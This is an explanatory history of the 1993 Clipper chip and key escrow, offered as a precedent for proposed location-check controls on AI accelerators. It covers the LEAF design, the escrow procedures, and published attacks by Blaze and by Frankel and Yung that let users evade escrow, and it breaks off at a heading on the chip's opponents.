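# The Clipper Chip and Key Escrow as a Precedent for Mandated Controls in AI Chips

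## What was the Clipper chip, and why was it proposed?

The US government announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones and other communications equipment, on 16 April 1993. The chip scrambled calls, but the government kept a copy of each chip's secret key so that police with legal authority for a wiretap could unscramble them. Some lawmakers and researchers now want to build other controls, such as location checks, into the processors that run AI. People debating AI chips cite Clipper because it is the best-known case of a government trying to put its own control inside a commercial chip.

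### Encryption and the wiretap

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The scrambling procedure is called a cipher, and the key is a secret number that controls how the cipher scrambles the message. Two people can use a publicly known cipher as long as they keep their key secret. An eavesdropper can still try every possible key, but each bit added to the key doubles the number of possibilities. The usual commercial cipher of the time was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted as a federal standard in 1977. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 72 quadrillion. Banks relied on DES to protect transfers between them.

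A wiretap intercepts a call on its way between the two ends. Since 1968 federal law has let police tap telephones in investigations of serious crimes once a judge finds probable cause. In 1992 American courts authorised 919 orders for electronic surveillance, 634 of them in drug cases. If a call is encrypted, agents with a court order still receive the signal but cannot understand it, so they learn little beyond the fact that the call took place.

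For decades this hardly mattered, because encryption was used mostly by governments, armies and banks. By the early 1990s it was moving into ordinary equipment. The FBI described the change to the White House in *Encryption* (1993), a briefing paper it wrote with the Justice Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The paper reported about 19 million e-mail users, who had sent nearly 15 billion messages in 1992, and cited a projection that 68 per cent of American households would have a cordless phone by 2000. AT&T and Motorola already offered encryption for cellular calls. The paper also noted that software publishers could include encryption at almost no cost.

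Free encryption software was spreading too. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which in principle let anyone with a computer encrypt e-mail. Jarvis and Martin interviewed veterans of the dispute in 2021 for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, and several remembered PGP as far too hard for the average person to use.

The FBI feared that encryption would stop its wiretaps from yielding evidence. One of its units forecast in 1992 that 60 per cent of tapped calls would turn out to be encrypted. Little had happened yet to support this fear. The bureau had also asked Congress that year for a law requiring telephone companies to design their networks for easy tapping, but the proposal found no sponsor. In July 1992 the GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that the FBI had neither fully analysed the technical alternatives nor worked out what they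 would cost. FBI officials conceded at the time that no investigation had yet failed for lack of a tap. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the bureau and supported Clipper, told Jarvis and Martin that the FBI "was not having all that much trouble dealing with crypto".

The forecast looked wrong in the years that followed. Between 2000 and 2005, American police and prosecutors reported encountering encryption in 129 wiretaps, and they were unable to get past it in only one. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, nonetheless told Jarvis and Martin that his agency had been right, and that criminals and terrorists are now misusing strong encryption much as it had expected. His view does not really contradict Denning's, because the officials of 1993 were worried about equipment that most people did not yet own, and they wanted a remedy in place before people bought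 it.

### AT&T's telephone device

AT&T's announcement of the TSD-3600D in 1992 turned the worry into a plan. The device was a box that sat between a telephone's base and its handset. It converted the speaker's voice into digital data at 4,800 bits per second and encrypted it with DES, and an identical box at the other end reversed the process (Matt Blaze, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, 2011).

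The two boxes did not need to share a key in advance. At the start of each call they ran a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret number over a line that others may be listening to. From that number they derived the session key, a temporary key for that one call. An attacker in the middle of the line could still listen by running a separate exchange with each side and relaying the conversation. To reveal such an attack, each box displayed a four-character code computed from the session key. The callers could read their codes aloud, and if the codes matched, there was no attacker between them.

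Police could learn nothing by tapping these calls, lawfully or not, and neither AT&T nor the telephone company held a key that a court could order it to hand over. According to Blaze, the government heard of AT&T's plans and worried that criminals would buy the device, and the NSA hurriedly designed an encryption system that allowed wiretapping. AT&T agreed to replace DES with the new system in return for the government's promise to buy a significant number of the new model, the TSD-3600E, which sold for more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the DES units, and they soon disappeared from the market. No other company ever released a full product built around the escrow system.

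Blaze offers this as a personal recollection, and he was not present when AT&T and the government made their deal. But the documents support the link he draws. On 9 February 1993, two months before the public announcement, FBI director William Sessions wrote to the National Security Council about Clipper and explained the chip by referring to AT&T's device.

The replacement chip used Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Skipjack's key has 80 bits, so an eavesdropper trying every key would have about 17 million times as many to test as with DES. With each call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), from which the government could recover the session key. To do this, the government needed the chip's unique secret key, and two separate agencies would each hold half of it. This arrangement, in which a third party holds copies of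 decryption keys and releases them under set conditions, is called key escrow. The proposal offered the public stronger encryption than DES against everyone except a government with a court order. Baker recalled Vice President Al Gore saying that the other options all meant painful compromises and that this one "elegantly addresses the issue".

### A voluntary chip

Clipper was never compulsory. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) called it "a voluntary program", and the legal instruments matched that description. President Clinton's directive, published by the White House as *Public Encryption Management* (1993), told the Attorney General to "request" that makers of encrypting communications hardware install the chip. It gave the Commerce Secretary six months to write a standard for buying and using such devices in federal systems that handle sensitive but unclassified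 information. The Attorney General was also to buy devices for the government's own use, starting with an order of several thousand, with money from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets.

The proposal was described as voluntary, and it did not require companies to make Clipper telephones or citizens to use them. Clinton wrote that he did not intend to stop private firms from developing other chips or ciphers that protected privacy and provided secure key escrow equally well, but he gave no such assurance about strong encryption without escrow.

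On 4 February 1994, the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) announced that the administration was carrying out the results of its encryption review. That month, ten months after the government proposed the chip, the Commerce Department issued the Escrowed Encryption Standard as Federal Information Processing Standard 185 (FIPS 185). Standards in this series govern federal agencies' computing equipment, but this one was optional even for them. It specified how a device should encrypt calls and escrow keys if an agency chose to buy one for its unclassified telephone traffic, and DES remained an approved standard. The government could still encourage adoption through its own purchases. A large federal order might make the chip cheap and common, and anyone who wanted a secure line to an agency that used it would need a compatible device.

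### Export rules as pressure

The government could exert more pressure through export law, which classed encryption as a munition, under the same regime as rocket launchers. An American company could make and sell encryption of any strength at home but needed a State Department licence to export it. Blaze recounts that officials let it be known they would never grant one for encryption they could not break. The licence requirement also covered free programs posted on the internet. US Customs began investigating the export of PGP in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the matter in 1996.

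Without an individual licence, companies could export encryption with keys of at most 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, 1/65,536 as many as a DES key, and a single personal computer could search them all in days. The software company Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with a 128-bit key for Americans and one with an effective 40-bit key for everybody else. Getting the American version was such a nuisance that most users in the United States ended up with the weak one as well. Jarvis and Martin describe this as the general pattern. Manufacturers often made only the weaker product to avoid the expense of making two, so the export controls also worked as domestic controls that Congress had never passed.

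The boundaries of US export controls on encryption could be odd. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked permission to export a diskette of source code from Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*. The State Department ruled that the diskette was a defence article, although more than 1,500 printed copies of the book had already sold overseas.

Clipper was supposed to free companies from the export limits on strong encryption, which the government eventually relaxed at the end of the decade. Blaze remembers the offer as strong encryption that companies could freely export. The White House's written announcement in April 1993 was more cautious. The government would review exports case by case, expected to grant licences to American companies that wanted the devices for their own communications abroad, and would consider wider sales later. Manufacturers considering the chip that spring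 therefore had no guarantee of a foreign market.

### The case for a ban

The White House left open what it would do if too few people adopted the chip voluntarily. In a question-and-answer sheet from April 1993, officials left it to the coming policy review to decide whether to restrict stronger encryption devices by law if the technical solution failed. They said they were not proposing an outright ban, but they also did not accept that every American was "entitled to an unbreakable commercial encryption product".

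The FBI had already taken a position in a classified 1992 report on new telecommunications technology, which Jarvis and Martin quote. The bureau warned that unregulated use of excellent cryptography would create "an electronic sanctuary" for crime. It called for a national policy that would give legitimate users protection their adversaries could not defeat, while letting police decrypt in real time. It argued for prohibiting any cryptography that could not meet this standard. Jarvis and Martin object that the bureau left out cryptographers' agreement that this goal was impossible without creating a systemic weakness, and that it did not explore the risk of government abuse.

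A working group of FBI, NSA and Justice Department officials reached the same conclusion in a February 1993 briefing paper sent to the White House. The paper said that technical solutions "will only work if they are incorporated into all encryption products", and that this required legislation. The reasoning is hard to fault on its own terms, since a voluntary chip exposes only the criminals who choose to use it and does nothing about encryption in software. The administration nevertheless announced a voluntary programme eight weeks after receiving the paper.

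The public learned of this only in August 1995, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigned against the chip, released FBI files it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. EPIC concluded that the FBI, with the NSA's concurrence, had strongly advocated outlawing encryption without escrow, and the files support that conclusion. The files, which the government heavily censored before release, do not show that the White House had accepted the advice, and the 1993 announcement contained no ban. Still, the FBI's position gave people more reason than they knew to suspect that the voluntary chip was a first step toward a ban.

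### AI accelerators

Today's dispute is about AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors for building and running AI models, such as the graphics processing units that Nvidia sells for data centres. Training a model consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of the individual multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. The largest models take tens of thousands of accelerators working together for weeks or months, so whoever controls the supply of these chips has some influence over who can build such models.

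That is the main reason the United States restricts their export. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences for sending the most capable accelerators to China, on the grounds that they could help its armed forces, its weapons programmes and its surveillance of its own citizens. Successive administrations have changed the limits several times. However, a licence does little to control a chip after it is sold. Resellers have passed accelerators on to barred users, a practice known as diversion.

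Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a chip or its firmware that help verify or enforce rules about where or how the chip is used. One bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make a location check a condition of export. Clipper offered a similar bargain, in that strong encryption was more likely to be approved for export if it included the government's key escrow feature.

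## How did key escrow work inside the chip?

A Clipper call used three secret 80-bit keys. The chip encrypted speech with only the session key, and used the unit key and family key to build the LEAF that it sent with the call. Each chip had its own permanent unit key, which was split between the two escrow agencies. All chips that could communicate with each other had the same family key.

NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (FIPS 185, 1994) defines these keys and the LEAF, but omits the cipher and the exact method of building a LEAF because the NSA kept both classified. The fullest public account of the rest is Denning and Smid's article *Key Escrowing Today* (September 1994). Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and Dorothy Denning had reviewed the classified parts as an outside expert. Both knew the system well and had reasons to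 defend it. Their article describes the safeguards at length but does not assess how well they would work.

### Setting up a call

When a caller pressed a button on AT&T's device, the devices at both ends of the call ran a Diffie–Hellman exchange to agree on a session key. Each device passed the key to its Clipper chip. Before encrypting, the chip also needed a 64-bit starting value, or initialization vector. A new starting value changes the encrypted output even when the key and the data stay the same.

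Each chip computed a LEAF from the session key, the starting value, its own identifier and its own unit key. Each box then sent the starting value and the LEAF to the other box, so every call carried two LEAFs, although both directions used the same session key.

The receiving chip took the starting value and the LEAF as a single 192-bit package and checked the LEAF. If the check failed, the chip rejected the package, and it would not decrypt without a valid one. AT&T's box also timed out if no valid LEAF arrived within a short time. Once both chips had accepted their packages, they began encrypting and decrypting the conversation with Skipjack.

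The receiving chip enforced escrow by refusing to decrypt any call that arrived without a LEAF. The callers had no use for the LEAF, since both boxes already held the session key and the receiving chip could not extract the key from the LEAF. Otherwise, callers who wanted Skipjack's protection without police access would have left the LEAF out.

### The contents of the LEAF

The LEAF had three fields, which add up to 128 bits.

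| Field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session key, encrypted under the unit key | 80 bits | Lets the government decrypt the call |
| Chip identifier | 32 bits | Shows which unit key to request |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip detect a false or altered LEAF |

The chip then encrypted all three fields together under the family key. Write E_K(x) for x encrypted under the key K, and ‖ for placing one string of bits after another. With F for the family key, U for the unit key, S for the session key, N for the identifier and C for the checksum, the structure is:

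LEAF = E_F( E_U(S) ‖ N ‖ C )

The session key was therefore encrypted twice and the identifier once. Someone with only the family key could tell which chip had sent a LEAF but could not read the call. Without the outer layer of encryption, any eavesdropper could have recognised the same chip from one call to the next.

The receiving chip used the checksum, which the standard calls the escrow authenticator, to test the LEAF against information it already had. It could not check the session key in the first field directly, because decrypting that field required the other chip's unit key. Blaze investigated what the checksum covered by experimenting with Tessera, a prototype NSA computer card containing a more advanced chip from the same family. The card rejected a LEAF if he inverted any one of its 128 bits. It also rejected a genuine LEAF saved from an earlier session key or paired with the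 wrong starting value. The checksum must therefore have depended on both the session key and the starting value. It was only 16 bits long, which became the design's best-known weakness.

Blaze's tests also suggested that the published layout of the LEAF was not quite accurate. Public descriptions put the checksum last, and a new starting value should have changed only the checksum. Skipjack encrypts 64 bits at a time, so a LEAF takes at least two blocks, and with the standard ways of linking blocks the first half would have stayed the same. But the whole LEAF changed. Blaze concluded that the chip used an unusual encryption mode, placed the checksum nearer the front, or fed the starting value into the encryption of the LEAF itself.

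### Splitting the unit key

VLSI Technology manufactured the first chips, and another contractor, Mykotronx, programmed them. Each blank chip received an identifier, a unit key and the family key. The standard required that these values go in "once (and only once)", so nobody could later give a chip a new unit key.

The programming took place in a vault, with at least one officer from each escrow agency present. Each agency supplied a random number, and a workstation mixed the two numbers with characters that the officers typed. From this mixture it produced pairs of random values. One value in each pair became a chip's unit key, and the other became the first of that key's two components. The workstation calculated the second component by combining the two values with an operation called exclusive-or.

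Exclusive-or compares two strings of bits position by position, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. Suppose that a unit key had only 4 bits and was 1011. The workstation draws a random first half, say 0110. The exclusive-or of 1011 and 0110 is 1101, which becomes the second half. Combining the two halves in the same way brings back the key:

| | |
|---|---|
| First agency's half | 0110 |
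| Second agency's half | 1101 |
| Unit key | 1011 |

Suppose a dishonest official at the first agency knows only 0110. If the other half is 0000, the unit key is 0110. If it is 0001, the key is 0111, and if it is 1111, the key is 1001. Each of the 16 possible missing halves gives a different key, and all 16 keys are equally likely, so the official knows no more about the key than a stranger does.

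Each half was as long as the key itself, so the word "half" is a little misleading. Cutting the key down the middle would have been much less safe. In the toy example, an official who held the first two bits, 10, would have had only four keys left to try. An official with 40 bits of a real unit key would have had to search only the other 40, which is no harder than breaking the 40-bit encryption that companies could already export. In June 1998 a member of a cryptography mailing list argued that a corrupt agency could have found a full unit key this way in a few hours. Blaze (1998) replied that the system did not split keys that way, and that one agency's half contained no information about the key provided the split was truly random.

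Splitting the unit key by exclusive-or protected it only after the two halves were separated. Under the standard, an escrow agent was supposed to independently generate and store each half. In the procedure that Denning and Smid describe, the agencies supplied separate random numbers, but one workstation generated the unit key and both halves. That computer therefore held the key and both halves during the programming session.

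The government tried to cover this gap with physical safeguards. The officers ran a program that erased the key data, then locked the computer's hard disk in a safe that took an officer from each agency to open. They also had to destroy the disks holding the original random numbers, or keep them in the safe until they could, according to *a bit more information on key escrow* (1994), a set of answers circulated that June. Before the halves left the vault, the workstation encrypted them under another key, assembled from one number supplied by each agency. Officers carried them away on floppy disks in tamper-detecting packages and stored the disks in double-locked safes.

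### From wiretap to decrypted call

The two escrow agencies were NIST and the Automated Systems Division of the Treasury Department. The administration named them in a February 1994 question-and-answer sheet, which Mike Godwin (1994) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, circulated online.

To read a Clipper call, investigators first needed legal authority for the wiretap, normally a court order. The telephone company then routed the suspect's line to a monitoring site. If the agents there suspected encryption, they ran the signal through a Key Escrow Decrypt Processor, a personal computer with a special circuit board. The processor needed the family key, which the government had also split in two, and two more officials each had to bring half on a disk.

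The processor removed the outer layer from both LEAFs and displayed the chips' identifiers. At this point the agents knew which chips were in use but could not understand the conversation. They had to ask the escrow agencies for the suspect's unit key, under rules in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components* (1994). These rules required a certification to both agencies that:

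- named the investigating agency and the person certifying the request;
- stated that the agency had legal authority for the tap, with a docket number or similar reference and the date on which the authority ended;
- gave the identifier of the chip and the serial number of the Decrypt Processor.

Two officers from each escrow agency then carried the encrypted halves to the monitoring site by hand. They checked the Decrypt Processor's serial number against the certification, loaded their disks and typed in the date the tap had to end. The processor decrypted the two halves and combined them by exclusive-or into the unit key. It used the unit key to decrypt the session key in the LEAF, then used the session key to decrypt the call. NIST knew of no way to recover a session key without first recovering both halves of the unit key.

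The suspect's unit key was enough to decrypt both sides of the conversation, because both chips used the same session key. Each call had a new session key, but the processor could extract it from the new LEAF, so the agents did not have to go back to the escrow agencies.

This meant the unit key could decrypt calls from well outside the period that a court order covered. Denning and Smid wrote that it "unlocks all communications encrypted by the chip". They explained that agents could use it to decrypt calls they had recorded before the key halves arrived, and could then listen to new calls almost in real time. Anyone else who obtained the key could also decrypt any recordings they had of the chip's calls, however old. Since nobody could change the unit key, an owner who feared that it had leaked would have had to replace the chip.

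The 1994 system relied on procedure to stop the police from using a unit key after a warrant expired. An agent had to command the Decrypt Processor to erase the key, and the escrow agencies received confirmation of the erasure. If no confirmation came, they were to alert the Justice Department. A missing confirmation would expose an agent who had kept the key in the machine, but it would not reveal a copy that someone had made earlier. Denning and Smid described plans to delete keys automatically and deliver them electronically, with the aim of decrypting calls within two hours of a valid request. When they wrote, the agencies had not yet released the key to any chip in use.

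### Secret cipher, sealed hardware

The NSA classified Skipjack to protect the escrow system. Like DES, the cipher did not need to be secret to be strong. If the agency had published it, programmers could have written Skipjack into free software without a LEAF, and the government would have given everyone strong encryption that it could not break.

The government worried most about rogue devices that could talk to genuine ones. Someone who knew Skipjack, the family key and the method of building LEAFs could have made a device that sent false LEAFs but still worked with an ordinary Clipper telephone. The answers of June 1994 give this risk as a reason for classifying the LEAF method as well, since its secrecy would still hinder a forger if the family key leaked. Officials worried less about devices that worked only with each other, because two people who both wanted to avoid police access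 could already buy or write another encryption system.

FIPS 185 required the chip to be highly resistant to reverse engineering, even by methods that destroyed it, so that a buyer could not read out the secret cipher. The hardware also had to hide the keys and prevent anyone from modifying them. A software version of Clipper could not have offered this protection, because a computer's owner can inspect and change its programs, and could have removed the step that checked for a valid LEAF.

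### What the user had to trust

Users could not inspect Skipjack and had to trust that the NSA had not weakened it. To reassure the public, the government let a few outside cryptographers, including Denning, examine the cipher. In July 1993 they reported no significant risk of a hidden trapdoor or of a successful attack by any known method. Buyers and other researchers could not check that conclusion until the NSA published Skipjack in June 1998. Within months Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir had found an attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds of scrambling, though it was only slightly faster than trying every key. As late as 2009 cryptographers knew of no attack on all 32, so the reviewers seem to have been right.

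Buyers also had to rely on the companies that made and programmed the chip. The hardware that prevented forgery also prevented owners from checking that the unit key was random or that the chip contained only what the standard described.

Splitting each key between two agencies protected users against one dishonest agency, but not against two that cooperated or that both obeyed an improper request. In testimony for the Justice Department that May, Harris (1994) stressed that Treasury's Automated Systems Division was separate from Treasury's law enforcement agencies and had experience with highly sensitive material. But both escrow agencies belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, and this was one of the opponents' complaints.

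The last safeguard was the warrant process, and its rules were looser than the division of the key suggests. The escrow agencies received a certification that a court order existed but did not have to see the order. In a federal criminal case, the investigating agency could provide this certification itself, and a government attorney then had to confirm it "as soon thereafter as practicable". The escrow agencies could therefore release a unit key before any lawyer had confirmed the request. For federal taps, the Justice Department had to verify afterwards that investigators had used the key lawfully and given it up, but for state and local taps the rules provided only that it "may" make such inquiries. All three sets of rules, for federal, state and foreign-intelligence taps, ended by stating that a defendant could not use officials' violations of the rules to have lawfully acquired wiretap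 evidence excluded from court.

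## What was wrong with the design?

The split keys and the warrant rules mattered only if a call carried a LEAF that the government could use. In 1994 Matt Blaze showed that a user could get Clipper's chips to accept a LEAF that was useless to the government. Blaze was a researcher at Bell Laboratories, a division of AT&T, which made the only Clipper telephone.

### How Blaze got a card

An NSA group visited Bell Laboratories early in 1994 to answer questions about key escrow. Blaze recalls that he and his colleague Steve Bellovin asked, half joking, whether they could post a summary on Usenet, a public discussion network. The visitors agreed, and the two men published a factual account, *Notes on key escrow meeting with NSA* (1994). A week later the agency invited Blaze to its headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, and he came home with samples of the Tessera card. The NSA asked him only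 to experiment with the card and perhaps find interesting uses for it, and agreed that he could publish his findings.

The Tessera card suited Blaze better than AT&T's telephone device because it plugged into a reader, which let his own software send data straight to the chip inside. With the telephone, he would have had to remove the chip, work out what its pins did and build a circuit to drive it. Most objections to Clipper at the time were political or depended on classified information. Blaze chose to study how the chip stopped people from using Skipjack without sending a usable LEAF, a question he could settle by experiment.

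### Guessing a LEAF

The receiving chip checked a LEAF only by its 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. A random 128-bit string therefore had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing as a LEAF for a given session key and starting value.

A user who did not know the family key could not calculate a string that would pass, but could find one by trial and error, because the sender's own chip tested LEAFs in the same way as the receiver's. The procedure was:

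1. Agree on a session key with the other party as usual.
2. Have the chip produce a starting value, and throw away the genuine LEAF that comes with it.
3. Load random 128-bit strings into the chip, with that starting value, until it accepts one.
4. Send that string in place of the LEAF.

The receiver's chip would also accept the string, and the conversation would be encrypted with Skipjack as usual. A wiretapper who removed the outer layer of encryption would find a correct checksum, but a random chip identifier and 80 random bits in place of the encrypted session key.

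Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, timed the search with a prototype card connected to a Sun workstation. Each trial took about 38 milliseconds, most of it spent passing data between the computer and the card. The average search would therefore take

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes.

Blaze had made no attempt to speed up the guessing of the checksum. The trials were independent, so 60 cards could finish in under 45 seconds. He also built a rogue version of a file-encryption program that worked just like the approved one, except that encrypting a file took an extra 30 to 50 minutes in the background. He noted that Ken Shirriff had apparently been the first to suggest guessing the checksum, in a Usenet post that January.

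Two people who both wanted to avoid escrow had easier methods. For example, the receiver could have his own chip generate a LEAF for the shared session key and load that one, so the sender never had to transmit a LEAF. The two chips would have different starting values, but in a common mode of encryption this garbles only the first block, and the sender could put a dummy block there. Blaze considered this less of a threat to the programme because it worked only between modified devices, whereas a user who guessed a LEAF could act alone and still communicate with anyone who had an ordinary escrowed device.

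### What the attack did and did not show

Blaze's method let users keep the strong cipher and escape the escrow, but it did not let outsiders read anyone's calls. He suggested that evading escrow made users slightly safer, since the LEAF was a possible point of attack. The Associated Press reported "a basic flaw in coding technology", and a reader could easily have concluded that Clipper calls were open to eavesdroppers. When the story circulated on a mailing list for cryptography activists, Metzger (1994) replied with a correct description of the result, as a way to use Skipjack without anyone being able to obtain the key.

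The attack was also of little use on the telephone. Few callers would wait 42 minutes for a connection, and they could not start the search early because each call had a new session key. Both callers would also have had to cheat, because otherwise a wiretapper could get the session key from the honest caller's LEAF. E-mail and stored files were more vulnerable to the attack, because they involved only one sender and one LEAF, and a delay mattered much less. The NSA had developed Tessera for these uses.

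NIST made the first of these points in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued on 2 June 1994, the day the story appeared on the front page of the New York Times. The statement quoted 28 minutes from Blaze's May draft, a figure he raised to 42 in the final paper. In the newspaper's report, which a mailing list preserved as *NYT article* (1994), Denning similarly said, "I don't think this undermines the Clipper".

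NIST also said that the designers had known about the weakness and accepted it. It explained why in a technical fact sheet, which Ferguson (1994) forwarded to the same list in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. Companies had opposed any checksum, because a single transmission error in the LEAF could then block a call. They later agreed to one if the whole LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The encrypted session key took up 80 bits and the chip identifier 32, which left 16 for the checksum. The designers had first planned a 25-bit identifier, but lengthened it so that several manufacturers could number their chips.

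NIST judged this adequate for telephones, the first intended application, and the evidence supports that. For data, NIST said only that the NSA had added safeguards to the production version of Tessera, without describing them.

### The cost of a repair

Blaze considered several repairs, and each had a drawback. If the chip took two seconds to check a LEAF, the average search would take about 36 hours on one card, but honest users would also wait longer to connect. If the chip shut down after too many bad LEAFs, an attacker could disable someone else's device by sending it bad ones.

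A longer checksum would have been a stronger fix. Expanding the LEAF to 192 bits would have made room for it, but would have meant redesigning much of the system. Blaze and Bellovin discussed the simpler option of dropping 16 bits of the encrypted session key and using the space to lengthen the checksum to 32 bits. Guessing a 32-bit checksum at 38 milliseconds a trial would have taken someone with one card about five years on average. The police would have had to guess the missing key bits, adding perhaps a few seconds to each decryption.

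None of these repairs would have stopped two users who cooperated to cheat. Blaze traced this to the system's purpose, which was to guarantee access for a third party who took no part in the call. Once the devices were on sale, the government could do little more to protect its interest. Its access depended on the chip not decrypting without a valid LEAF, and users were free to operate the chip in ways its designers had not intended. With Tessera, the user's own software controlled the card. Blaze expected programmers to distribute patches over the internet that defeated escrow, much as others had supplied pirate cable-television descramblers, and he expected the patches to take little or no skill to install.

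### Borrowed LEAFs

Yair Frankel of Sandia National Laboratories and Moti Yung of IBM found a different problem. They accepted that society needed both wiretaps and privacy, and asked whether Clipper could provide them. Their 1995 paper, *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, describes an attack they called squeezing, in which a criminal uses an honest person's LEAF. They carried it out on two real Clipper chips.

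Suppose Alice, who is honest, has a Clipper conversation with Bob, who is not. Bob's equipment now holds the session key, Alice's starting value and Alice's LEAF. Bob then calls an accomplice, reuses the session key and sends Alice's LEAF instead of his own. The accomplice's chip accepts it because it is a genuine LEAF for that key and starting value.

Bob still has to encrypt his words with Alice's starting value, but the chip always chose its own when encrypting. Frankel and Yung got around this by running the chip in decryption mode, where it accepted Alice's starting value and LEAF. The chip encrypted by generating a stream of bits and combining it with the message by exclusive-or, so decrypting a string of zeros produced the stream itself. They could then combine that stream with any message.

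Police who tapped Bob's call would find the identifier of Alice's chip. They could read the call only by obtaining Alice's unit key, which would also open every other call her chip had made. Bob could therefore cause the release of an innocent person's key or make Alice appear to have taken part in a crime. A criminal could also falsely claim that a LEAF proved where his own chip had been. Frankel and Yung imagined a gang running a premium-rate telephone line to collect LEAFs from privacy-conscious callers.

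The experiment was limited because Frankel and Yung entered the session keys by hand. In a Diffie–Hellman exchange, such as the one in AT&T's device, both parties influence the key, so Bob could not have made another honest user accept the old key. He would have needed an accomplice and modified equipment.

Their second attack strengthened Blaze's. Two cheating users agree on a session key and derive a second key from it with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. They encrypt their conversation with the first key but transmit LEAFs made for the second. Each receiver discards the incoming LEAF and loads one that his own chip made for the first key. A wiretapper sees valid LEAFs from real chips and obtains a unit key from the escrow agencies, but recovers only the second key, which does not decrypt the conversation. The attack needed no search, so it would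 have worked during a telephone call, and a longer checksum would not have prevented it.

Frankel and Yung thought the designers could have prevented the theft of LEAFs by making each session key depend on the identities of both chips. To stop two cheating users, the chips would also have had to authenticate the messages themselves, and Frankel and Yung warned that doing this for every message would add a very large overhead.

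### The secret cipher

None of these attacks affected the Skipjack cipher itself. Five outside experts from Sandia, Georgetown University, the communications company BBN, AT&T and the Amperif Corporation examined it in 1993. They published their findings in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) five weeks after their first meeting.

The SKIPJACK Review's interim report considered two kinds of attack. One was to try every key, which it calculated would take a year on a machine built from 1.2 billion one-dollar chips. It also assumed that the price of computing would halve every 18 months. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so it would be 24 × 1.5 = 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993.

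The other kind was a mathematical shortcut, possibly one that the NSA had planted. The reviewers tested whether Skipjack's output looked random, searched for weak keys and compared its structure with that of ciphers the NSA used for classified data. They found no weakness and concluded that the cipher would remain strong even if its design became public.

The reviewers admitted they had no time for a full evaluation, which would have taken many person-years. They concentrated instead on the NSA's process for designing and testing the cipher, and NSA staff helped program and run their tests. One of the five reviewers, David Maher, was also working on using the chip in AT&T's telephone device. The NSA had briefed the panel on the LEAF, but the reviewers left the rest of the escrow system for a later report. Their interim findings therefore reassured the public about the cipher, but the weakness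 Blaze found the following spring was in the LEAF.

The NSA published Skipjack in June 1998. The next day, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues announced in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998) that after several hours' work they could break a version with 16 of the 32 rounds faster than by trying every key. They took this as a sign that the design might not have "huge margins of safety".

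Their later attack used impossible differentials. Skipjack treats each 64-bit block as four 16-bit words. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) proves that if two blocks differ only in the second word as they enter round 5, they can never differ only in the first word after round 28. The difference at round 5 means the blocks must have the same fourth word after round 16, but the difference after round 28 would require their fourth words to differ there, which is a contradiction.

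An attacker can use this to eliminate keys by encrypting many chosen pairs of blocks and partly decrypting the results with trial keys. Any key that produces the impossible difference is wrong. Against 31 rounds, the attack takes about 2⁷⁸ steps, compared with 2⁸⁰ possible keys. It also needs at least 17 billion chosen blocks and 2⁶⁴ bits of memory, or about 2.3 million terabytes, so it was never a practical threat.

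Other results suggested that the NSA had given Skipjack only a small security margin. Biham and colleagues found that removing just three of the cipher's 320 exclusive-or operations let them break all 32 rounds in seconds on a personal computer. But nobody had found a comparable weakness in the actual cipher. A decade after Skipjack's release, Kim and Phan (2009), in *Advanced differential-style cryptanalysis of the NSA's skipjack block cipher*, studied attackers who could see data encrypted under several related keys, which the NSA had probably not designed the cipher to resist.

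### Hardware against free software

Blaze later argued that Clipper's dependence on hardware was an economic flaw that a better checksum could not have fixed. By the 1990s, companies could often add encryption in software at almost no cost per copy, while Clipper required a special chip in every device. Buyers would have had to pay more for a product that differed mainly in giving police access.

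The chip also limited what companies could build. According to Blaze and Bellovin's notes, manufacturers could not buy loose chips. They could install them only in approved products, and NIST had to approve how each product used the chip. The NSA seemed to hope that government orders would cover the technology's fixed costs, so that private competitors would have to sell many more units to match its price. The notes describe this hope as somewhere between implied and explicitly stated.

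Frankel and Yung pointed out that if the devices were cheap, criminals could buy many and switch between them. Investigators would have needed a new unit key for each chip, which could have made it very hard to listen to calls as they happened.

Criminals also had no need to buy the chip. In answers reprinted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the White House said in July 1993 that it would not propose a law limiting other encryption, because it hoped to make escrowed products "the easiest and most available privacy protection". NIST (1994) repeated the promise when it approved the standard. Criminals could therefore use PGP or a telephone without escrow, or encrypt a message with another cipher before it reached the Clipper chip. NIST played down Blaze's attack for this reason, saying that people who wanted to avoid police access "would most likely choose simpler alternatives".

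## Who opposed the chip, and who defended it?

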